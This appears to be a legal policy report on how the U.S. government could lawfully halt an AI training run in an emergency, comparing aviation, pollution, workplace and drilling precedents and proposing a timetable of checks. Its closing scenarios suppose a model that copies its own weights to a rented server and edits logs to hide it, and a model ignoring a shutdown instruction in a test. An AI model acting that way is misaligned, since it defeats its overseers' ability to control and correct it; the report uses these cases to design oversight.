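| For how long | Until the FAA withdraws it | 60 days, and at least 14 more if the EPA sues | Five days if the employer had no notice, longer after a hearing |
| Review | The company has 60 days to petition an appeals court | The EPA must go to court to keep the order alive | The judge reviews the evidence before the order |

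### Grounding an aircraft

The aviation rule in the U.S. Code leaves the most discretion to one official, and the FAA used it to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The FAA at first reaffirmed that the aircraft was safe while dozens of other countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

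On March 13 the FAA received new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data on the flight path. The acting Administrator grounded the fleet that day. His order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites "some similarities" between the crashes and the possibility of a shared cause, but does not identify the cause. It let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, and airlines could get permits to move empty planes for storage or repair.

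The order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX covered both versions of the plane because their designs were nearly identical. Officials could use the same reasoning to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, since they share one underlying model. That reasoning would not support stopping every laboratory's models after an accident at one of them.

The grounding had no end date and lasted 20 months. The law required the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately, but the agency did not propose the required repairs until August 2020. It lifted the ban that November, on the terms in its *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Airlines had to complete the repairs on each U.S. aircraft already in service before it flew again, and pilots needed new training. Perez points out that the return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the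 end of the accident investigations. The same standard would make sense for AI, since a developer may be able to fix a fault before anyone can fully explain it.

Regulators can sometimes address a safety risk without ordering a complete shutdown. In 2023 the federal car-safety agency recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature, and Tesla made the changes with a software update while the cars stayed on the road.

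An airline that challenged the grounding would have faced a difficult standard. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* requires the court to accept the FAA's factual findings if they are supported by "substantial evidence", meaning enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept them. The court can suspend an order for good cause, but few judges would have done so after two crashes. In the Ohio case, nobody has died, and the two sides could reasonably interpret the same test results differently.

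### Closing a refinery

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act puts more of the burden on the government. The EPA is supposed to sue a dangerous polluter, and may issue its own order only if a lawsuit would be too slow. Before doing either, it must consult state and local authorities. EPA's *Guidance on Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999) calls Section 303 a "gap-filling" authority for a wide range of dangers.

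In early 2021, the Limetree Bay refinery on St. Croix, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, had several accidents that released oil and air pollutants, and many residents reported getting sick. On May 14, the EPA ordered the refinery to stop operating, audit its equipment and plan repairs. The government sued 59 days later, on July 12. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation*, the company agreed to remove the danger before any restart and to give 90 days' notice.

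The Limetree Bay case is weak evidence of how the power works against an unwilling company, because the company had told the EPA on May 13 that it would stop voluntarily, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in its complaint. There are few other examples, since the EPA had used such shutdown orders only a handful of times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden EPA Sends Early Signal of Tough Pollution Enforcement* (2021).

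Sixty days is also too long for a training run, because the Ohio developer could lose the whole 29 days without the government ever going to court. Until 1990, an order expired after 24 hours unless the EPA sued, and a lawsuit extended it to 48 hours or for as long as a judge allowed. Under that rule, the government would have had to sue by the thirteenth day of the run.

### Workplaces and railroads

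A safety inspector who finds workers in imminent danger cannot close the site. OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* directs the inspector to warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. The order may let some people stay to shut down equipment safely.

If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, a worker at risk of injury can also sue to make the Secretary seek one. None of the AI bills discussed earlier has an equivalent, although an engineer might see alarming test results that federal officials will not act on.

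Railroad law is a compromise between these systems. The Secretary of Transportation can issue an emergency order alone, but the order lapses after 30 days if someone has requested a review that is still unfinished. However, the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* lets the Secretary keep the order in force by deciding in writing that the emergency continues, so the Secretary could avoid the deadline with a short memorandum.

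### Whether the developer must get a hearing first

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law," which ordinarily means some kind of hearing beforehand. The usual test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three things:

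- the importance of what he stood to lose;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra procedure.

In Ohio, the developer would lose about $4.8 million of computing a day at $2 per chip-hour. The risk of a mistake is considerable because experts may disagree about what tests of an unfinished model prove. An hour with the engineers might clear up a misreading. The government has a huge interest in preventing a biological attack, but less interest in skipping the hearing, because one more day of training would take the run from about 41 percent complete to 45 percent, and a partly trained model on a secure cluster is unlikely to hurt anyone overnight. The case for skipping the hearing would be stronger if someone were copying the weights to an outside server.

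*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is the best authority for acting before a hearing. A 1977 law required the Secretary of the Interior to close a surface mine immediately if an inspection found a violation that immediately endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. A trial judge found the criteria too subjective, noting that inspectors had closed one company's operations three times, at significant cost to the company, under orders that were later overturned. He also thought the Secretary should have to answer within 24 hours.

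The U.S. Supreme Court reversed him on both points. It held that protecting public health and safety can justify closing a business before a hearing, and that the overturned orders showed the appeals were working. Nobody had shown that the Secretary could answer faster than five days. The Court also found the criteria more specific than others courts had accepted, including the aviation standard.

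The mining law defines danger partly by whether a rational person would expose himself to it. That standard works for a mine but not for an AI cluster, where the engineers next to the chips are safe. A drafter would have to define the danger some other way, such as by test results.

*Hodel* suggests that judges would accept an emergency shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, but the Court in that case relied on the "prompt and adequate" hearings that followed a mine closure. A mine operator was entitled to an answer within days, whereas the bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security refuse a company's petition by not answering it.

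### Seeing the government's evidence

A hearing is of little use to a company that does not know the evidence against it. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks, restricted the project. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The government had not shown Ralls its evidence, and the Defense Production Act barred judicial review of the President's decision.

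In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the company Ralls. The court could hear the case because it was reviewing the process behind the President's decision, not the decision itself (Ropes & Gray 2014). The government had to tell Ralls what it was doing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. JD Supra describes the ruling as narrow because officials could keep classified evidence secret and Ralls could not challenge the final decision. Even if a new AI statute barred judicial review, companies could probably still challenge the process behind an order.

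The June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no facts, which is hard to reconcile with *Ralls* unless the emergency allowed the government to provide them later. The 90-minute deadline that Anthropic's source described would not have helped, because a company cannot answer evidence it has not seen. In Ohio, most of the unclassified evidence would be the developer's own test results. The classified part, such as intelligence about a particular terrorist group, might be what the developer most needed to dispute.

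These protections depend on having property to lose. Ralls had already bought the wind farms, and the Ohio developer owns its chips. Under a licensing system, a developer still waiting for a permit might have a weaker claim. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators to specify what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

### The drilling moratorium that came back

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued.

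Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on June 22. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters," according to Perez, and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The department had also weakened its case by implying in its safety report that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, when several had not.

Salazar withdrew the moratorium and issued a new one on July 12 with largely the same effect. He gave more evidence for it and defined the ban by type of drilling equipment instead of water depth. Feldman held the department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck more than $500,000 in legal fees, but the Fifth Circuit reversed him because his injunction had forbidden the department to enforce the May moratorium, not to issue a new one. Salazar lifted the second moratorium early, in October 2010.

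The economic damage may have lasted longer, though estimates vary widely. Perez cites one account of about 60,000 lost Gulf Coast jobs and a 71 percent fall in deepwater permits. A federal estimate in September 2010 was much lower, at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, most of them lost temporarily.

The case is a warning against stopping every laboratory because one has an accident. Congress can authorize industry-wide orders. PHMSA's *Enhanced Emergency Order Procedures*, for example, implements a 2016 law that allows emergency orders across all or part of the pipeline industry. But the government still needs evidence that the danger is common to the businesses it closes, which it had for the 737 MAX order but not for the May 2010 moratorium.

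*Hornbeck* also suggests that a developer that wins its case could soon face another order. The government could withdraw the order that lost and write a better one within weeks, or it could rely on another statute, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Whether courts accept a finding of emergency

The government usually argues that judges should not second-guess a President's finding that an emergency exists. Several National Guard cases tested this argument in 2025. Federal law lets the President take control of state Guard troops in an invasion or rebellion, or if he cannot enforce the laws with the "regular forces."

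In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit let President Trump keep National Guard troops in Los Angeles. It rejected the government's claim that courts could not review his finding, but asked only whether the finding was within a "range of honest judgment." In October a trial judge in Oregon applied that lenient test to a similar deployment in Portland and still ruled against it, because she thought the President's finding was "simply untethered to the facts." A Ninth Circuit panel suspended part of her ruling, and a majority of the court's judges then voted to rehear the panel's decision.

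In *Trump v. Illinois* in December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the President deploy the Guard in Illinois. It concluded that "regular forces" probably meant the military, and that the government had not shown a legal basis for using the military to enforce the laws there. The Court did not base its refusal on doubts about the President's account of events in Chicago.

In the February 2026 tariff ruling, the majority likewise decided what IEEPA allows and did not question the President's findings of emergency. A trade court had gone a little further in May 2025. IEEPA lets the President act only to "deal with" the declared threat, and the court held that the tariffs over illegal drugs did not meet this condition because they only put pressure on other governments. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds. A pause in Ohio would meet the condition more easily because it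 would directly keep the model away from the terrorists who wanted it.

The Ohio developer would therefore probably lose if it argued that its model is not dangerous, unless the government's evidence is very weak. It would have a better chance arguing about the meaning of the statute or the lack of a fair procedure.

### Getting an injunction

A developer that sues needs a preliminary injunction, since a final judgment would come too late to help. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In that case the Supreme Court gave great weight to military readiness and lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, although the sonar might have injured whales.

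Courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable harm, but they can if the company has no way to recover it. The developer's weak claim for compensation would therefore help it, because it could argue that it would never recover the lost computing time. The last two conditions would be harder to meet. A judge would have to weigh a loss of $4.8 million a day against some chance of a biological attack, and even a small chance might be enough to keep the order in force.

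A win might also help only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. If the government capped training nationwide, the first developer to win would be free to continue, but its competitors would have to sue separately or bring a class action. The Court left open whether judges can set aside an agency's order for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. That question may not matter for export controls, which are mostly exempt from the act.

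### A judge on call, or a hearing within days

Federal judges can already act within hours. They approve some search warrants by telephone, and under ordinary court rules they can, without hearing from the other side, issue a temporary restraining order that lasts up to 14 days. For the Ohio run, officials could call a judge on the evening of the twelfth day and have an order by morning.

This would force officials to set out their evidence before the developer lost anything. The Pentagon, for example, could not have penalized Anthropic in February 2026 before writing the memorandum to justify the penalty. But the judge might hear only one side and know little about AI, and few judges would want to refuse an urgent request about a biological weapon.

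A hearing within days after the order gives a better chance to respond to the developer, whose engineers could explain the test or repeat it with the government watching. But the chips would already be idle, and a judge who lifted the order would feel responsible for whatever the model did next. A five-day wait for the hearing would also cost the developer about $24 million in lost computing.

Congress lets the Attorney General start foreign-intelligence surveillance alone in an emergency, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. A similar rule would suit an order to cut off compute to AI agents that are breaking into a hospital's servers, because even an hour's delay could do serious damage. An order to restrict a training run can usually wait until a judge approves it by telephone.

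### Sixty days to challenge a 29-day run

The AI Kill Switch Act and the aviation law both give a company 60 days to seek review in an appeals court, but neither sets a deadline for the court to rule.

Suppose the government stops the Ohio run on day 12 until further notice. The developer could file its challenge as late as day 72, about six weeks after the run would have finished. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's exclusion. At that speed, a developer that filed immediately would get its ruling on day 212. By then, its competitors might well have released newer models.

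If the order lasts only thirty days, it ends on day 42 and the government can argue that the case is moot, as it could against Legion LegalTech. The developer would then have to show that it reasonably expected another order, and even if it won, it would not get back the month it lost.

Judge Lin took 17 days to issue her first ruling in the Anthropic case, which is fast for a federal court. The Ohio run also has 17 days left when the alarming results arrive. If the government had to win a full hearing before stopping the run, the developer could finish the model while the judge was writing the opinion. Under the five-day limit in the mining law, the developer could get an official's answer by day 17 and challenge a refusal in court that week.

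## Which limits would prevent abuse without causing delay

Deadlines for judges protect only companies willing to sue. The National Emergencies Act originally also let Congress end an emergency itself by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in INS v. Chadha (1983).

### Why the existing limits fail

According to Little's History.com article, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four. It also let Congress end any later emergency by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President.

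*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. Immigration officials suspended his deportation under a law that let either house of Congress cancel the suspension, and the House did. The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha because a vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, which the Constitution requires both houses to pass and then send to the President. By the same reasoning, the concurrent resolution in the 1976 Act was invalid, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) calls the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto effectively insurmountable.

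President Trump declared a border emergency in February 2019 to get around Congress, which, as Goitein writes, had repeatedly refused him the money he wanted. Both houses voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed it.

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* reports 48 emergencies in force. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list shows at least 45, of which fifteen began before 2009. Two emergencies concern Iran, one from 1979 and one from 1995, and the White House (2026) described the second as separate when renewing it. The 1995 emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal notice had come too early.

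Courts rarely fill the gap because, as Diamond explains, they often treat the declaration itself as a political question, and nearly 100 emergency powers require only a declaration. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump declared an energy emergency over insufficient supply, although his administration was also trying to block wind projects. He used the emergency to waive the DPA's limits on federal investment in industry, and he renewed it a year later without further explanation.

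### Making emergencies lapse

The main reform would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. The *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Chip Roy and Democrat Steve Cohen, would end a declared emergency after 30 calendar days unless Congress had enacted a joint resolution approving it. Each annual renewal would also require a joint resolution. This procedure is consistent with *Chadha* because the resolution goes to the President, who would presumably want to sign it.

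Congress would also have to approve the particular powers the President had named, and members could strike some of them. If Congress did not approve the emergency, the President could not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. Opponents could not hold up the approval resolution for long, because it would leave any committee that had not acted within ten days, and debate would be limited to a few hours in the House and ten hours in the Senate. Congress could therefore finish in about two weeks.

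Cohen and Roy reintroduced the bill on August 20, 2026. An earlier version cleared a House committee in September 2024, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act Requiring Congressional Approval* (2026). The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports the change, describes a similar Senate bill from the same period, the REPUBLIC Act. Another House bill would also require congressional approval and end every emergency after five years, according to Congress Docket's *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025). It has been in committee since June 2025.

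The ARTICLE ONE Act's 30-day deadline for Congress to vote on a declared emergency is sensible, but it would do little to limit emergency powers over AI. It would not apply to the DPA's allocation power, export controls or the AI Kill Switch Act, because none of these depends on a declared emergency. IEEPA does require one, but the ARTICLE ONE Act leaves out emergencies that rest on a separate list of laws, and earlier versions exempted those resting on IEEPA alone. Even without that exemption, a 30-day pause on AI computing would be over before Congress had to vote. A statute on AI therefore needs its own expiry rule.

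### Why an independent commission is not the answer

The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely rules out keeping the power from a President by giving it to an expert commission whose members the President could remove only for misconduct. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The Court upheld the firings 6–3 and overruled a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency enforcing a law against private parties exercises executive power, and that the President must be able to remove the people who run it.

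An order to stop a training run enforces the law against a private party, so a President could fire any commissioner who refused to issue one.

On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to protect the governors of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far. The exception rests on the history of the national banks that Congress created in 1791 and 1816, and no institution from that period resembles an AI regulator.

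Congress can still set procedures for agency decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorums and supermajority votes among the options, and warns that they could leave an agency slow or unable to act. That is a severe drawback for an emergency power. Suppose four of five commissioners had to approve an order. If the President fired two of them, the vacancies would make the power hard to abuse, but would also prevent anyone from using it against a real danger until the Senate confirmed replacements.

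*Slaughter* leaves more room for bodies that only investigate and inform. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the President cannot remove, could examine an order and publish its findings. A statute probably could not require the office's consent to the order, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an officer who answers to Congress may not execute the laws. Federal judges are the only officials who can block an order without risking removal by the President, so the binding checks have to go through them.

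### Limits before an order issues

Limits on an emergency power mostly reduce its wrongful use, but each one risks adding to the cases where the power is needed and goes unused. Perez describes both kinds of failure in the use of an escalator's stop button. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason can also injure riders.

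**A narrow trigger** prevents officials from acting on a general fear of AI or on a trivial fault such as a deleted database. It adds almost no delay, because officials would have to gather the evidence anyway. But it can leave out some dangers, since nobody can list them all in advance. The draft trigger given earlier, which was based on controlled tests, would not cover a model that actually escaped during training, so logs of what a system has done should also count as evidence.

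A narrow trigger does little to prevent abuse if officials can use a broader law instead, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Congress should make the new statute the only way to halt AI computing on safety grounds, as it did with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. A President who then used the Defense Production Act for the same purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest.

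**Requiring a written finding by two officials** would prevent one secretary from issuing an order out of a grudge. It would also rule out a binding demand by telephone, like the one Anthropic's source described in June. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security only to consult two others. Getting a second signature might take an hour or two, provided the law names deputies who can sign when an official is asleep or abroad.

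The second signature is a modest protection because both officials would work for the same President. In October 1973, the Attorney General and his deputy both refused to fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and both left office. A third official then carried out Nixon's order, but the public could see that two others had refused.

**Technical certification** requires a named expert to confirm that the evidence meets the trigger. The expert might be the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests new models. This guards against an order based on a misread test. It may also be the slowest of these limits, because repeating a difficult test can take days. The certificate should therefore come after the order, and the order should lapse if the certificate does not arrive.

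Certification would be much faster if government experts already knew the model. In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the laboratories, and Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. An evaluator who had watched a run from the start might certify the evidence in hours.

### Limits on what an order may do

A duty to choose **the least restrictive measure** stops officials from closing a whole company over one faulty product. Requiring them to try each milder step first would cause dangerous delay, so they should only have to explain in writing why those steps would not work. In Ohio, one milder step would be to disconnect the cluster from outside networks and let the training continue. That might be enough if officials feared theft, but not if the finished model itself was the danger.

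**Equal treatment** means that officials must treat companies in the same position alike, or explain why not. In a 1949 case about advertising on trucks, Justice Jackson argued that no practical restraint on officials is more effective than making them apply to everyone the rule they want to impose on a few. In June, the government would have found it awkward to explain the difference in treatment, given Anthropic's tests of other models.

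Comparing every laboratory's models could take weeks, so officials should also do this after issuing the order. They should base the comparison on evidence about each company. Otherwise they might satisfy the rule by stopping every company, as the Interior Department did with deepwater drilling in 2010.

**A ban on using the power to obtain services or contract terms** would address the kind of pressure that the Pentagon put on Anthropic, and would cause no delay. The statute could disqualify any department that is negotiating with the company from signing the finding, and require the government to give the judge its recent communications about contracts. The ban would also rule out the draft DPA order that assigned the Ohio chips to vaccine work, but the government would not need such an order if the statute plainly authorized a halt.

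### When Congress names one company

The Constitution bars Congress from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that single out a person or group for punishment without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named government employees whom a House committee considered subversive.

A law can name someone without being a bill of attainder, as long as it does not punish them. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that took custody of only President Nixon's papers, calling him "a legitimate class of one." In 2018 the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's software, because Congress was protecting government networks. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Bill of Attainder Clause protects corporations, but the D.C. Circuit assumed that it does.

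An act suspending Fable 5 until Anthropic repaired a particular fault would probably survive a challenge under the Bill of Attainder Clause. An act permanently barring Anthropic from training models would look much more like *Lovett*, especially if members denounced the company's politics during debate. The clause restricts Congress, so a secretary's order against one company is not an attainder. The company would have to rely on due process and its other rights.

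This creates a problem for the expiry rule, because if Congress has to vote on whether to extend an order, it will be voting on one named company. The resolution should extend the order only for a fixed period, repeat the safety finding, let the company resume once it meets the stated conditions, and preserve the company's right to challenge the order in court.

### Limits on how long an order lasts

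Automatic expiry would have prevented the open-ended wording of the June letter, and it does not delay the initial order. An order could lapse while the danger continues, so officials need a way to renew it on evidence, but they should not be able to reissue it on the same facts. The order also has to specify what the company must do to restart. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez examined fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

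**Rising approval requirements** make each extension harder to get than the one before. Two secretaries might issue an order, a judge might let it run for a month, the President might have to sign the next extension personally, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. This limits abuse by a department more than by a President whose party controls Congress. It could help such a President, because an order that Congress had expressly approved would be harder to challenge.

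**A public report** lets competitors, customers and journalists check the government's account. In June the public saw Lutnick's letter only because Bloomberg published it. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a report to Congress but not to the public, and the text from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu exempts from disclosure laws the nonpublic information that companies submit. A public report due two weeks after the order would not delay the order. The report would need a secret annex, since a full account of how someone got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same.

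**An inspector general**, an agency's internal watchdog, could look for patterns that don't show up in any single case, such as orders issued only against the President's critics. This review also causes no delay, because it happens after the orders are issued. But an inspector general is a weak protection alone. In January 2025 President Trump fired about seventeen of them without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. The Government Accountability Office should have the same access to the files.

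Together these limits would meet many of the demands that limited-government critics made in The Hill in 2023. The critics wanted the DPA to have tighter definitions, a larger role for Congress and more transparency, and thought Congress should otherwise consider letting the law lapse.

### A sample timetable

The following timetable is this report's own illustration and comes from no bill. Hour 0 is the moment the order takes effect.

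| Time | What has to happen | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Two officials sign a finding that identifies the trigger, the evidence, the measure chosen and the conditions for restarting. The company receives it with the unclassified evidence. | No order |
| Hour 24 | A judge on call reads the finding and lets the order stand. | The order lapses |
| Hour 72 | The technical expert certifies that the evidence meets the trigger. | The order lapses |
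| Day 7 | The judge hears both sides and rules. | The order lapses |
| Day 14 | The government publishes its report and explains how it has treated other companies with similar results. | The judge may lift the order |
| Day 30 | The President personally signs an extension on updated evidence, and the judge approves it. | The order ends |
| Day 90 | Congress has passed a joint resolution extending the order for a fixed period. | The order ends |

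If nothing is escaping or attacking, officials should call the judge before hour 0. They should do this with the alarming test results in Ohio, where a few hours make little difference.

### A loss of control during training

Suppose the Ohio developer trains its model partly on tasks in which the model can use a computer. At two in the morning on the twelfth day, an engineer discovers that the model has found a stray password, started copying its unfinished weights to a rented server, and edited the log to hide the copying. She calls the government's emergency line.

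Officials take three hours to write the finding and get both signatures. In that time the cluster performs another 4.3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4 percent of the planned training, so the delay makes little difference to the training.

If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. An order that requires two signatures cannot be issued that quickly. Only the developer can stop the transfer in time, with a system that cuts the connection automatically, so the statute needs to require developers to maintain one at all times. The order can still stop the training, secure the checkpoint and apply to the company that owns the rented server.

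The rest of the timetable works fairly well. The judge on call reads the log and lets the order stand. By hour 72, the government's expert has replayed the episode on an isolated machine and ruled out a human intruder. At the hearing on day 7, the developer persuades the judge to let its engineers run the model on disconnected machines to find the cause. According to the public report, another laboratory had used the same practice tasks, its model behaved the same way, and that laboratory has also received an order.

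On day 26 the expert confirms that the developer has met the conditions, and training resumes from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. At $2 per chip-hour, the halt has cost about $125 million.

If the evidence were harder to interpret, seventy-two hours might be too short to establish whether a model is hiding an ability, and an honest expert might refuse to sign the certification. The order would then lapse despite a real danger. Congress could let the judge approve one extension of the certification deadline, but officials acting in bad faith could also use it.

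### An order against a company out of favor

Suppose a different developer earns $10 billion a year from a popular model. Its chief executive has criticized the President, and the company has just refused a contract with a federal department. Officials cite a laboratory test in which the model ignored an instruction to shut down. Three competitors' models did the same in that test.

The order is issued anyway because both secretaries want to keep their jobs and the finding looks respectable on paper. The judge on call has heard only the government's side and is reluctant to risk lifting the order. The company loses about $27 million in revenue a day.

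At hour 72, the expert must decide whether a result that four models share shows that this one is out of control. If she refuses to certify that it does, the order lapses after the company has lost about $82 million in revenue. If the President fires her and her replacement signs the certification, the company can tell the judge on day 7 and present the competitors' results and the correspondence about the contract.

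Judges do not usually investigate whether an official's stated reasons are the real ones, but the Supreme Court did in 2019, when it found that the first Trump administration had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Diamond wants courts to give emergency measures similar scrutiny, with hearings on the evidence and wider access to documents. If the judge saw the competitors' test results, she would probably end the order. By then, the company would have lost about $192 million in revenue, and some of its customers would have moved to the competitors.

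A week is much better than the 18 days of the June order or the 200 days the D.C. Circuit took over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, but it may still be long enough to punish a company. The government might also put the test result in a classified file, which the company could not rebut and the judge would hesitate to question. And officials who lost could look for new facts and start again at hour 0.

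The timetable is least effective against an order that is threatened but never issued. An official could call the chief executive, mention what a week offline would cost, and ask whether the company had reconsidered the contract. If the company signed, as it well might, there would be no finding for a judge to review and nothing to include in the public report. The ban on seeking contract terms covers that call, but it can be enforced only if someone reports the call, and a company that has decided to give in probably won't.
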